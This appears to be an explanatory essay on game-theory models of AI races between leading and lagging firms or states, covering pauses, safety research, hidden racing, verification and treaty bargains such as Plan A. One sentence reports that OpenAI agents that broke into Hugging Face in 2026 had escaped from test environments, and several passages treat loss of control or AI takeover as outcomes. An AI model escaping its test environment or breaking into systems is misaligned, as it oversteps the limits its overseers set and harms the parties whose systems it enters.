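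| Laggard's choice | If the leader deploys partially | If the leader deploys fully |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Deploy fully | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The leader would deploy partially against a patient laggard and fully against a reckless one. In the reckless case, disaster follows about 25% of the time. If the laggard caught up, the risk would fall only to 22%, because evenly matched rivals would also deploy fully.

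*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar motive among AI companies as "benevolent preemption". A developer that thinks its rivals are less careful concludes that it must get there first, so it speeds up. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the leader is right to think that the laggard's deployment is more dangerous, because everyone can see who knows more. Real developers can each believe this about the other, and then both speed up.

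The laggard's chance of winning from behind is enough to make a gap more dangerous than a tie, even without the leader's wish to forestall a disaster. In a version of the model where an accident harms only the state that caused it, neither side has a safety reason to stop the other from deploying, but a gap is still riskier under the same broad conditions.

### When safer technology makes the race riskier

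A third party that makes the most powerful versions of the technology safer can increase the risk of disaster if the states were holding back because those versions were dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, a leader and a laggard both wait if full deployment has a 22% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research cuts that to 16%, both deploy fully. Under the model's rules, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4% to 17%.

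Further safety improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying fully and can't become more reckless. They also reduce it when enmity is high, because the states would deploy anyway and are safer with safer technology. Sharing a modest safety advance is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the risk of disaster in the cases the paper examines.

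### Three states, and helping one side

With three states, more than one can be in the lead. One leader and two laggards are the safest combination when either enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. Between these conditions, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either of the other combinations. The paper supports this comparison with numerical examples, so it is less general than the result for two states.

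Stafford and colleagues accept that when a hostile and capable laggard is ready to gamble, an outside country could make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But they warn against treating this as general advice. Institutions that build trust might work better, as might rewards and penalties that discourage both sides from deploying the technology.

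The wrong remedy could also increase the danger. Helping a hostile laggard draw level with the leader makes the race safer, but giving a hopeless laggard more capability without closing the gap makes it more dangerous. Diffusion can have either effect. If rivals can steal each other's secrets, a laggard may catch up and become more careful, or it may get just enough technology to make a gamble worthwhile. A leader that expects to lose its advantage to theft also has a reason to use it quickly.

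### What the model leaves out

In this model, both sides gain knowledge at the same fixed rate and research costs nothing, so the laggard can't catch up by working harder or save money by dropping out. In the patent races, by contrast, the main choice was how much effort to make, and a laggard far enough behind gave up to avoid the cost. The assumption of equal speed is doubtful for AI, given the American lead in computing power. If the leader learned faster, the laggard would have less hope of catching up by waiting and so more reason to gamble early, though the leader might also reach the safe level sooner.

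That perfectly safe third level gives both sides a reason to be patient. In a version of the model where level 3 is as risky as the others, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are high, much as before. But with only three levels of knowledge, the model can't show how small a gap has to be before a laggard becomes careful.

The race also ends only when a state succeeds or causes a disaster, and the distance between the states doesn't directly affect the chance that an attempt succeeds. This describes a laggard that can still produce a decisive system from behind, but not one that has lost any realistic chance and might quit. Stafford and colleagues expect that in a race that ends when the laggard gives up, effort and corner-cutting would both peak around the point where it is about to quit, but they leave that race for future work.

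## Why a leader may pause while the laggard keeps going

In September 2026, the leader asked for a slowdown and the laggard refused. Two models from 2026 can produce the same pattern between rational rivals who both fear a disaster. In each, the leader may slow down even though it knows the laggard won't.

### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

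There is no danger while the more advanced firm is no further along than safety research. Once it gets ahead, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, or rate at which disasters occur, either stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up with the firm's existing model.

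Each firm's profits rise at a rate *α* with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's capability, so both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the only reason to slow down is the risk of disaster.

In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a laggard always races. Racing earns it more and adds no danger while it is behind, because the danger depends only on the leading firm's position. The leader may race some way past the safety threshold, but at a point it chooses, it pauses until either safety research or the laggard catches up. If safety research catches up first, the leader moves at the speed of that research while the laggard closes the gap. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up, both move at that speed. If safety research is too far behind, though, the firms would lose too much by waiting, so they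 keep racing.

### Two cutoffs for the hazard

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If both move at the speed of safety research, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, which is faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but they also face the hazard. Racing together is better for them only if the hazard is below this difference in growth rates.

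A firm whose rival will race regardless loses (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth if it slows down, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than this loss.

These two comparisons give the cutoffs in the paper's main theorem. When the hazard rises with distance, the theorem uses an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which racing from the safety threshold would be worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

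| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

Between the cutoffs, two firms tied at the safety threshold both prefer to pace together, but neither wants to pace if its rival is determined to race. This is a coordination game like the stag hunt.

### What the leader gets for waiting

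In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety research, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time.

If the laggard keeps racing after catching up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its initial profit rate. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader prefers to race. But if the laggard starts pacing once the two are level, slowing down is worth 0.3699 by the paper's formulas. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up.

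The same formulas show what happens with a larger lead:

| Lead | Slow down, and the laggard then paces | Slow down, and the laggard races on | Race from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3699 | 0.3396 | 0.3448 |
| 0.2 | 0.3534 | 0.3368 | 0.3448 |
| 0.3 | 0.3444 | 0.3352 | 0.3448 |

With a lead of more than about 0.29, the leader races even if it is sure that the laggard would pace after catching up. The leader has to give up its whole lead before the laggard will slow down, so a larger lead means slowing down alone for longer, whereas in the one-shot models it allows more safety. But above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety threshold gains from slowing down no matter how far ahead it is.

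In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's pause lets its rival catch up, whereas Amodei promised that the United States would keep its lead. They wrote the model for firms, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

The firms in the example are also very impatient. They value a profit one unit of time away at only 5% of the same profit today. If a unit were ten years, that would be a discount rate of 30% a year. This impatience is why racing can be an equilibrium even though the paper's formula gives it an 80% chance of causing disaster within one unit of time. More patient firms are more willing to pace.

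Faster safety research also favours pacing. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the threshold, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cutoff to 0.8, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as the firms, because the firms get ahead of it so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

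### When rivals can hide their models

In the analysis so far, each firm can see how capable the other is. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a company could race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it.

Suppose two firms are level and agree to pace, and each will race forever if it finds that the other has cheated. A cheating firm can race unseen for the length of the delay. By the time its rival responds, it leads by the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*, and it keeps that lead because both firms are now moving at full speed.

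With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.9, honest pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.382 if the delay is 0.3, and 0.410 if the delay is 1. Firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is no more than about 0.61. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it with any delay, because racing isn't worthwhile even against a rival that never retaliates. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside group that tests AI models, such as METR, follow their internal research.

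In this version, a model poses no danger until the firm deploys it. Yet the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from test environments. If models are already dangerous before deployment, a firm that races in secret faces the danger before it earns the extra profits, so these figures overstate the temptation to cheat.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can resume after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a race in which a firm that stops cannot restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. The firms start out equal, and one that stops too early gives its rival a permanent lead.

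If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, competition can't push the technology past the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival would never advance again. In one of the paper's examples, the firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if being ahead doesn't affect how they split the market. If a lead of one unit wins 73% of the market, they may go as far as 3.5.

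When it takes time to detect that a rival has stopped, each firm would rather stop second. The firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that hasn't noticed yet, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, racing until a disaster happens becomes an equilibrium.

Firms may also suspect that their rival will never stop. At low levels of trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Better monitoring can then backfire, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and stopping at once is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again only if detection gets even faster.

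In this model the firms would like to stop together, but each fears becoming the laggard. A reversible pause is less risky, because a firm can resume if its rival doesn't follow.

### Why the laggard needs a worse catastrophe to stop

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that states could adopt a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. The paper's model is a one-shot race between two states, similar to the one by Armstrong and colleagues, except that each state can only race or pause.

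A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses develops more slowly but is perfectly safe if it wins. ("Pause" is an odd name for this option, since one of the states wins the race even if both pause.)

A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*. *W* is the winner's advantage, which works like enmity in the earlier models. If control is lost, both states get −*C*. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set *C* to zero, so a disaster could never be worse than a total defeat, but in this model it can be much worse.

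The size of the lead and the uncertainty of the technology determine each state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1, which makes defeat worth nothing, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. It still wins 62% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races, and 97% if it races while the laggard pauses.

Suppose the leader pauses. The laggard can win 12% of the time by pausing too, or 38% of the time by racing. About 68% of its victories when it races are therefore victories it would not have had otherwise. But racing adds a 15% risk to all of its victories, including those it would have had anyway. The expected cost is 0.15(1 + *C*) per victory, because a loss of control takes away the prize and costs a further *C*. The laggard races as long as

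0.68*W* > 0.15(1 + *C*).

With a winner's advantage of 1, it stops racing only when *C* reaches about 3.56.

If its rival pauses, a leader can raise its chance of winning from 88% to 97% by racing. Only 9% of its victories then depend on racing, which isn't enough to justify the risk even if *C* is zero. The laggard's threshold is higher because more of its victories depend on racing.

A leader facing a laggard that races has more reason to race, since pausing would cut its chance of winning from 88% to 62%. But pausing also makes its own victories safe. With these numbers, it pauses once *C* reaches about 1.35. (Some intermediate lines in the paper's appendix contain misprints, but its final thresholds follow from the payoffs.)

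The full set of payoffs, with the leader's first, is:

| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.60 / −0.05 | 0.45 / −0.20 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.57 / 0.26 | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| Leader races, laggard pauses | 0.68 / −0.12 | 0.53 / −0.26 |
| Both pause | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.12 |

When *C* is 1, both states race. When *C* is 2, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing, regardless of what the other does. The leader's pause still cuts the risk of catastrophe for both states, from 15% to about 6%.

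### Four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues call the case in which only the leader pauses "Subversion". In "Preemption", both states race, and in "Safe Harmony", both pause. "Trust" is a coordination game, so they might do either. The thresholds for level states and for a lead of 0.2 are:

| Cost of losing control | Level states | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.35 to 1.59 | Both race | Only the leader pauses |
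| 1.59 to 3.56 | Trust decides | Only the leader pauses |
| 3.56 to 8.86 | Trust decides | Both pause |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead can therefore make it more or less likely that both states pause. When *C* is 2, evenly matched states might both pause if they trusted each other, but a laggard 0.2 behind would race even if it trusted the leader to pause. When *C* is 5, evenly matched states might still race out of mistrust, but a state with a lead of 0.2 pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

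Subversion is possible only if the lead is more than about 0.13. A state that pauses while its rival races loses 0.15 of its lead, so a leader with a much smaller lead would probably lose by pausing alone.

*C* measures how much worse a loss of control would be than a total defeat, in units of the gap between defeat and victory. A government that thought the gap between extinction and defeat was ten times the gap between defeat and victory would have a *C* of 10, and would pause in every case in the table. But governments act on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm has been rising, citing open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not where any government's *C* lies between 1 and 10, and the choice to pause depends on that value. A companion essay, *The Selfish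 Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. It adds that mistrust and problems with verification might prevent a moratorium even if both sides would gain from one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the much bleaker conclusion that a catastrophe shared equally by all the players can't deter them from racing, however large it is, because it enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in the model by Roussel and colleagues, because a state that pauses makes its own victory safe. The size of the catastrophe can therefore deter a state only if pausing makes the catastrophe less likely.

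### The case for the laggard pausing first

The pseudonymous writer enterthewoods came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*. If the laggard is going to lose anyway, it might as well lose to a leader that has time to be careful, so it should stop and let the leader verify that it has. The leader, no longer under pressure, can then pause too.

The argument requires that:

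- the laggard can't catch up while both sides keep their current speeds;
- the leader won't slow down out of caution by enough to let the laggard overtake;
- the laggard would rather live under a victorious leader than have an AI take over;
- the first side to cross some threshold of capability gains control of the world, so there is no consolation prize for a capable runner-up.

Under these conditions, the laggard loses nothing by pausing, so even a small chance that the leader will pause in response gives it a reason to pause. The laggard also doesn't need to think that the risk of an AI takeover is high, as long as a pause by the leader would reduce that risk.

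The leader has to know whether the laggard has resumed, and be sure that it could then resume too and stay ahead, even if someone discovers a new method during the pause. It doesn't need a promise that the laggard will stay paused.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the states choose at the same time, so a laggard can't influence the leader by pausing first. If it could, the payoffs in the earlier table would support the argument when *C* is 1. When both race, the laggard gets −0.05. If it visibly paused first, the leader would pause too, because pausing would be worth 0.88 to the leader and racing only 0.68, and the laggard would get 0.12. The laggard would then be tempted to resume, but if the leader could see this and resume too, the laggard would be back to −0.05. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning in this example, so the argument doesn't require its position to be hopeless.

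When *C* is 2, the argument fails because the leader pauses anyway, and the laggard then gets 0.21 by racing but only 0.12 by pausing. If the laggard knows the leader is cautious, it has no reason to pause first, so the argument needs the condition about the leader's caution. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the laggard races whether or not the leader waits, and if the laggard slowed down, the leader would be less willing to wait.

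enterthewoods raises several of the objections. Real races are more chaotic than the argument assumes, and a laggard not far behind could catch up with some luck. A laggard may also think the leader is so evil that an AI takeover would be preferable, in which case it should race. A leader that pauses may discover that the danger is much worse than it thought, then refuse to resume even if the laggard does.

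A commenter on *Pause from Behind* welcomed its attempt to go beyond a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but said that a superintelligent AI would be a new player with its own interests rather than a tool for whichever country built it. On this view, building one could lead to many outcomes besides victory for the leader or human extinction. Enterthewoods replied that a superintelligence outside human control would probably kill everyone quickly, but agreed that a more even contest might be worth modelling.

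On 24 May 2026, enterthewoods added a note mostly withdrawing the argument, because AI progress might not be smooth enough for such a sequence of pauses and a short pause seemed far from sufficient to make AI safe. The second point means the laggard might gain very little by pausing, but it doesn't refute the original logic, because the laggard still loses nothing under the stated conditions. How long a leader could realistically pause depends on its catch-up time and on how quickly a halted laggard could restart.

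### What second place is worth

The laggards in these arguments behave differently largely because second place is worth different things to them.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the race has no finish line, and a laggard makes money throughout. In the example with a lead of 0.1, it starts with 74% of the leader's profits. Every improvement raises its income, so it would give up income by pausing even if it had no hope of taking the lead.

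Roussel and colleagues set the value of second place at 1 − *W*. If this is at least 78% of the value of winning, a laggard 0.2 behind pauses even when *C* is zero, because winning is not worth the added risk. If second place is worth nothing, the laggard races until *C* reaches 3.56. But the laggard's payoff depends only on who wins and whether the winner keeps control, so a close second is worth no more than a distant one.

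*Pause from Behind* assumes that second place is better than an AI takeover, but that the laggard gains nothing by narrowing the gap unless it wins. As enterthewoods notes, however, a "second-rate" superintelligence might be very useful, especially if AI develops slowly and favours defence over attack. The laggard would then have a reason to continue even after giving up on first place.

A leader could offer the laggard other benefits in return for stopping. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain would have to make second place attractive without giving the laggard a way to win.

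A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* objected that China is less interested in winning a race to superintelligence than in spreading cheap models through its economy and using AI in industry. If so, a weaker model is still valuable to China, and China resembles the laggard in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* more than the one in *Pause from Behind*. It might then accept a limit on superintelligence more readily than a slowdown in all AI development.

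## What a laggard gains from an agreement and what it asks for

Two rivals can both gain from a safety rule and still fail to agree on one, because most of the gain may go to the leader. The laggard may then ask for something besides safety, such as a chance to catch up or a share of what the leader discovers.

### Dividing the gains from a safety rule

In the one-shot race model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 at an enmity of 0.8 can afford safety of only 0.25. Its payoff is 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05. Suppose that a binding rule now makes both sides take full precautions. The leader still wins, but its AI is certain to work, so its payoff rises to 1. The laggard's rises to 0.2, which is what losing to a safe rival is worth to it. (Armstrong and colleagues don't study such a rule. These figures and the ones below are an illustration calculated here from their payoffs.)

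The rule multiplies both payoffs by four, but the leader gains 0.75 and the laggard only 0.15. As long as the leader stays in front, the laggard gains (1 − *e*) times as much as the leader, where *e* is enmity, so it gains nothing when enmity is 1.

A catch-up guarantee changes how the expected benefits are divided between leader and laggard. Suppose it gives the laggard a 25% chance of finishing first, with full safety whoever wins. At an enmity of 0.8, each side values its own win at 1 and its rival's at 0.2. The laggard's expected payoff is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the leader's is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8.

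| Leader's payoff / laggard's payoff | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0 |
| Full safety, leader certain to win | 1 / 0.20 | 1 / 0 |
| Full safety, laggard has a 25% chance | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.25 |

The leader loses exactly what the laggard gains from the guarantee. When enmity is 1, the guarantee is the laggard's only reason to sign, but the leader still does much better under the agreement than in the race.

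The further ahead the leader is, the less it would concede. At an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead would accept up to a 94% chance of the laggard winning if the only alternative were the race, while a leader that is 0.6 ahead would accept no more than 31%. Only a leader less than 0.48 ahead would accept an even chance for both sides. A leader that is 0.8 ahead can already be fully safe on its own, so any concession is a loss.

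The rule also has to be binding. With a lead of 0.2, a laggard that secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8 would overtake the leader, and its payoff would be almost 0.8 instead of 0.2.

### Lock-in and the commitment problem

In this illustration the laggard has no chance of winning without an agreement, so it loses nothing by signing. A real laggard usually has some chance, which it would lose under an agreement that locks in the leader's lead. Suppose the laggard would win the race 25% of the time, and the winner's AI would work 25% of the time. At an enmity of 0.8, racing is worth 0.1 to the laggard and a safe defeat is worth 0.2, so it would still prefer the safe defeat. At an enmity of 1, racing is worth 0.06 and a safe defeat is worth nothing, so it would refuse the agreement.

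Some leaders openly want to lock in their lead. Anthropic has argued that if the United States and its allies stopped China from evading chip controls and copying American models, they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and that this would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. A laggard could easily see that argument as a reason to stay away from an agreement. Weaker states have sometimes signed anyway. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including some that the winning side imposed on a weaker enemy.

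A laggard that accepts second place in return for compensation also worries that the compensation may stop. This is a *commitment problem* because the leader would like to make a believable promise, but both sides can see that the leader will later have no reason to keep it.

Stafford and Trager show how this can destroy a deal before it starts. Suppose the leader pays the laggard every year to do no research, while the leader keeps making discoveries. The gap grows until the laggard wouldn't race even without the money, so the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing shortly before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, and plans to stop paying even earlier. Each step moves the end of the deal earlier, until neither side agrees to it.

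One large payment at the start also fails unless somebody can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

### Paying in technology

In Stafford and Trager's solution, the leader shares knowledge with the laggard to secure its agreement. Their model has two states that can fund research in each period, and research sometimes yields a discovery. The states split the benefit of ordinary discoveries that both know about, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of those it alone knows about. Any new discovery at the frontier may also be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, rewards the winner and hurts the loser. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

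Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. But when the leader makes the breakthrough, it hands over nothing. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology for free, and since the leader has already tested it, the laggard doesn't repeat the leader's accidents. But the laggard never catches up. It gained a chance of winning in the earlier illustration, whereas here it gives up the chance it has in return for not falling further behind.

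Sharing can work where cash fails because the laggard's threat to resume racing doesn't weaken with time. After ten years the laggard is as far behind as on the first day, so the leader has the same reason to keep sharing. The advantage over cash is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off. If discoveries are slow, cash can also work, because the laggard expects the payments to last a long time, and in some cases only cash works.

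The pact can also survive some secrecy. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard still may not cheat, because secret research costs money, an accident would expose it, and it gets the leader's technology for free anyway. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to share something on fixed dates. That pact can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating.

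### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary AI is not very valuable, a laggard settles more easily the further behind it is. A laggard with little hope of winning then accepts the pact, or drops out without being offered anything.

When ordinary AI is valuable enough, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is. The leader shares technology only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and the laggard accepts only if it is far enough behind to prefer the pact to trying to win. In one of the paper's examples, both sides keep the pact if the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard prefers to race if it is one behind, and the leader prefers to stop sharing if the laggard is three or more behind.

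Higher stakes can make this bargain easier. In the same example, the harm from losing the race is four times the cost of research in each period. If the two were equal, the laggard would be willing to give up the breakthrough at any distance, but the leader would not fear the race enough to share at any distance.

The upper limit on the gap disappears if the laggard's accidents are costly enough, because the leader will then share technology just to stop the laggard's research. If ordinary AI is too valuable compared with the accidents, no gap allows an agreement. A China that mainly wants cheap models for its industry would keep going regardless, so the relevant case may be the one in between, where the upper limit holds. Nobody knows how many months correspond to one "discovery", so the model can't be used to tell whether a seven-month gap is too small, too large or about right. Stafford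 and Trager suggest avoiding this measurement problem by requiring the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The historical case is the 1968 treaty in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft that banned the transfer of weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would divide the world permanently into haves and have-nots. Some of the objectors were on a 1958 American intelligence list of countries that could build a bomb within ten years. They demanded access to civilian nuclear technology in return for signing.

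The superpowers began revising the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967. Article III of the final treaty requires that inspections not hamper economic and technological development. Article IV obliges all members to help one another with equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

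Stafford and Trager see these negotiations as an example of their middle-sized gap. The nuclear powers made concessions because some countries were close to building a bomb, and most countries accepted because they weren't too close. They also report the historian Dane Swango's objection that the United States ratified the treaty without committing itself to help members, and shared nuclear technology with some countries outside it. Stafford and Trager defend the more limited claim that the offer of help could still have persuaded countries to join. Alliances also protected many countries that had no bomb of their own, so the small number of nuclear powers is, by itself, weak evidence that the technology bargain worked.

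Laggards also posed a much smaller threat to the leader in the nuclear case than they do in the model. A country that broke the nuclear bargain would have been the sixth or seventh to get the bomb, whereas a laggard that breaks the AI pact in the model hopes to be first and end the race. This greater danger might make a leader either more eager to bargain or more reluctant to share anything.

The most serious objection is that the help a laggard receives in return for restraint makes it easier to do what it promised not to do. Some of the studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to get them. One of those studies also finds that countries that sign the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers refused to help countries that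 had not joined a non-proliferation agreement.

With AI, it may be even harder to separate permitted technology from forbidden technology. In the model, both belong to the same sequence of discoveries, and the leader keeps to the agreement because the laggard could use the shared knowledge to race. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, extra capability can also tempt a laggard with little hope of winning to gamble. The technology that makes the laggard's threat credible can therefore make the laggard more dangerous if the agreement fails.

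### What Plan A offers the side behind

The most detailed recent proposal for a deal is Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, then pause it at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. AI Futures Project wants the deal to include all major powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

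Under a plan that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, China could climb to the same capability ceiling as the United States, see how American companies train their models, and obtain a larger share of the world's computing power. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls letting China see how the models are trained "a serious concession to China". The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep some of its lead in computing power.

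Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't want a deal yet, because they believe their position will improve with time. They might change their minds if they came to fear losing control of AI or concluded that they weren't going to catch up. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 quotes a passage from the plan that makes the same argument. In that passage, the United States has a large lead in both capability and computing power by 2029, and its lead in computing power makes its lead in capability grow. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, since it would be giving up a winning position.

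The illustration above leads to a similar answer if an enforced tie gives both sides an even chance. At an enmity of 0.8, each side would then get 0.6. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard gains 0.55 and the leader gains 0.35. With a lead of 0.6, the laggard gains 0.45 and the leader loses 0.15. So the growing American lead that would make China want Plan A could make the United States refuse it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Washington is most likely to reject the concessions that most attract Beijing, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Those who proposed Plan A put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

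### What each guarantee costs the leader

An equal ceiling eliminates the leader's whole lead in capability once the laggard reaches the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the two countries would raise the ceiling together at the same rate under Plan A, so the leader would keep advancing but couldn't regain its lead. Under a stricter limit, the leader gives up more of the technology's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until it can be made safe, potentially for decades.

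With *delayed duties*, the leader accepts a limit now and the laggard accepts it later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. For AI, how much the leader loses depends on the length of the delay and how fast the laggard can copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a laggard that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, meaning knowledge that originated with the leader. The laggard has less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. By the paper's equations, a six-month exemption would close about three fifths of the gap in capability. Delayed duties also reverse the commitment problem, because the leader has to trust the laggard to stop when the exemption ends.

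A *fixed ratio* can preserve the leader's position or weaken it a great deal, depending on the number. Before the deal in Plan A, the United States has 80% of the world's computing power, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The United States keeps its lead over China, as Kokotajlo promises, but the lead shrinks from ten times China's computing power to less than twice.

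A leader can't take back technology once it has shared it. Stafford and Trager's leader hands over old discoveries one at a time and can stop if the laggard cheats. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their algorithms and training methods, though not the finished models, so the laggard would catch up on research and keep what it had learned even if the deal collapsed.

*Shared benefits*, such as money or access to finished AI systems, lower the leader's rank the least and are the easiest to withdraw. Under Plan A, countries other than the United States and China would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because those countries couldn't do much with AI on their own. For the same reason, they would have trouble making the two leading countries keep the promise.

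### Enforcing the deal from behind

Plan A addresses the commitment problem by making each side able to destroy the other's new data centres. American ones might be built in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

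Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique and is sympathetic to the plan overall, doubts that the laggard would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. The American advantage in computing power would go from about two to one back to ten to one, which would hurt China's chances of winning. China would therefore carry out the threat only if it feared a runaway AI more than defeat. Davidson also worries that if the deal ended and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a much stronger position than before.

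Catching up can also make a deal harder to police. In Gan's model, each side needs enough time to respond if it discovers that the other has secretly resumed development. A laggard six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, but only 4.4 months if its computing power equals the leader's. Deterring it from cheating then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Even without such a guarantee, computing power grows during a pause, so a cheater can catch up faster each month. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative and depend on assumed payoffs, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

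### Why the weaker side may fear inspection

Gan's model leaves out the security risk of being monitored. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security, and that often no level of openness meets both conditions. The information that confirms compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to the announcement of Vaynman's Belfer Center seminar, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

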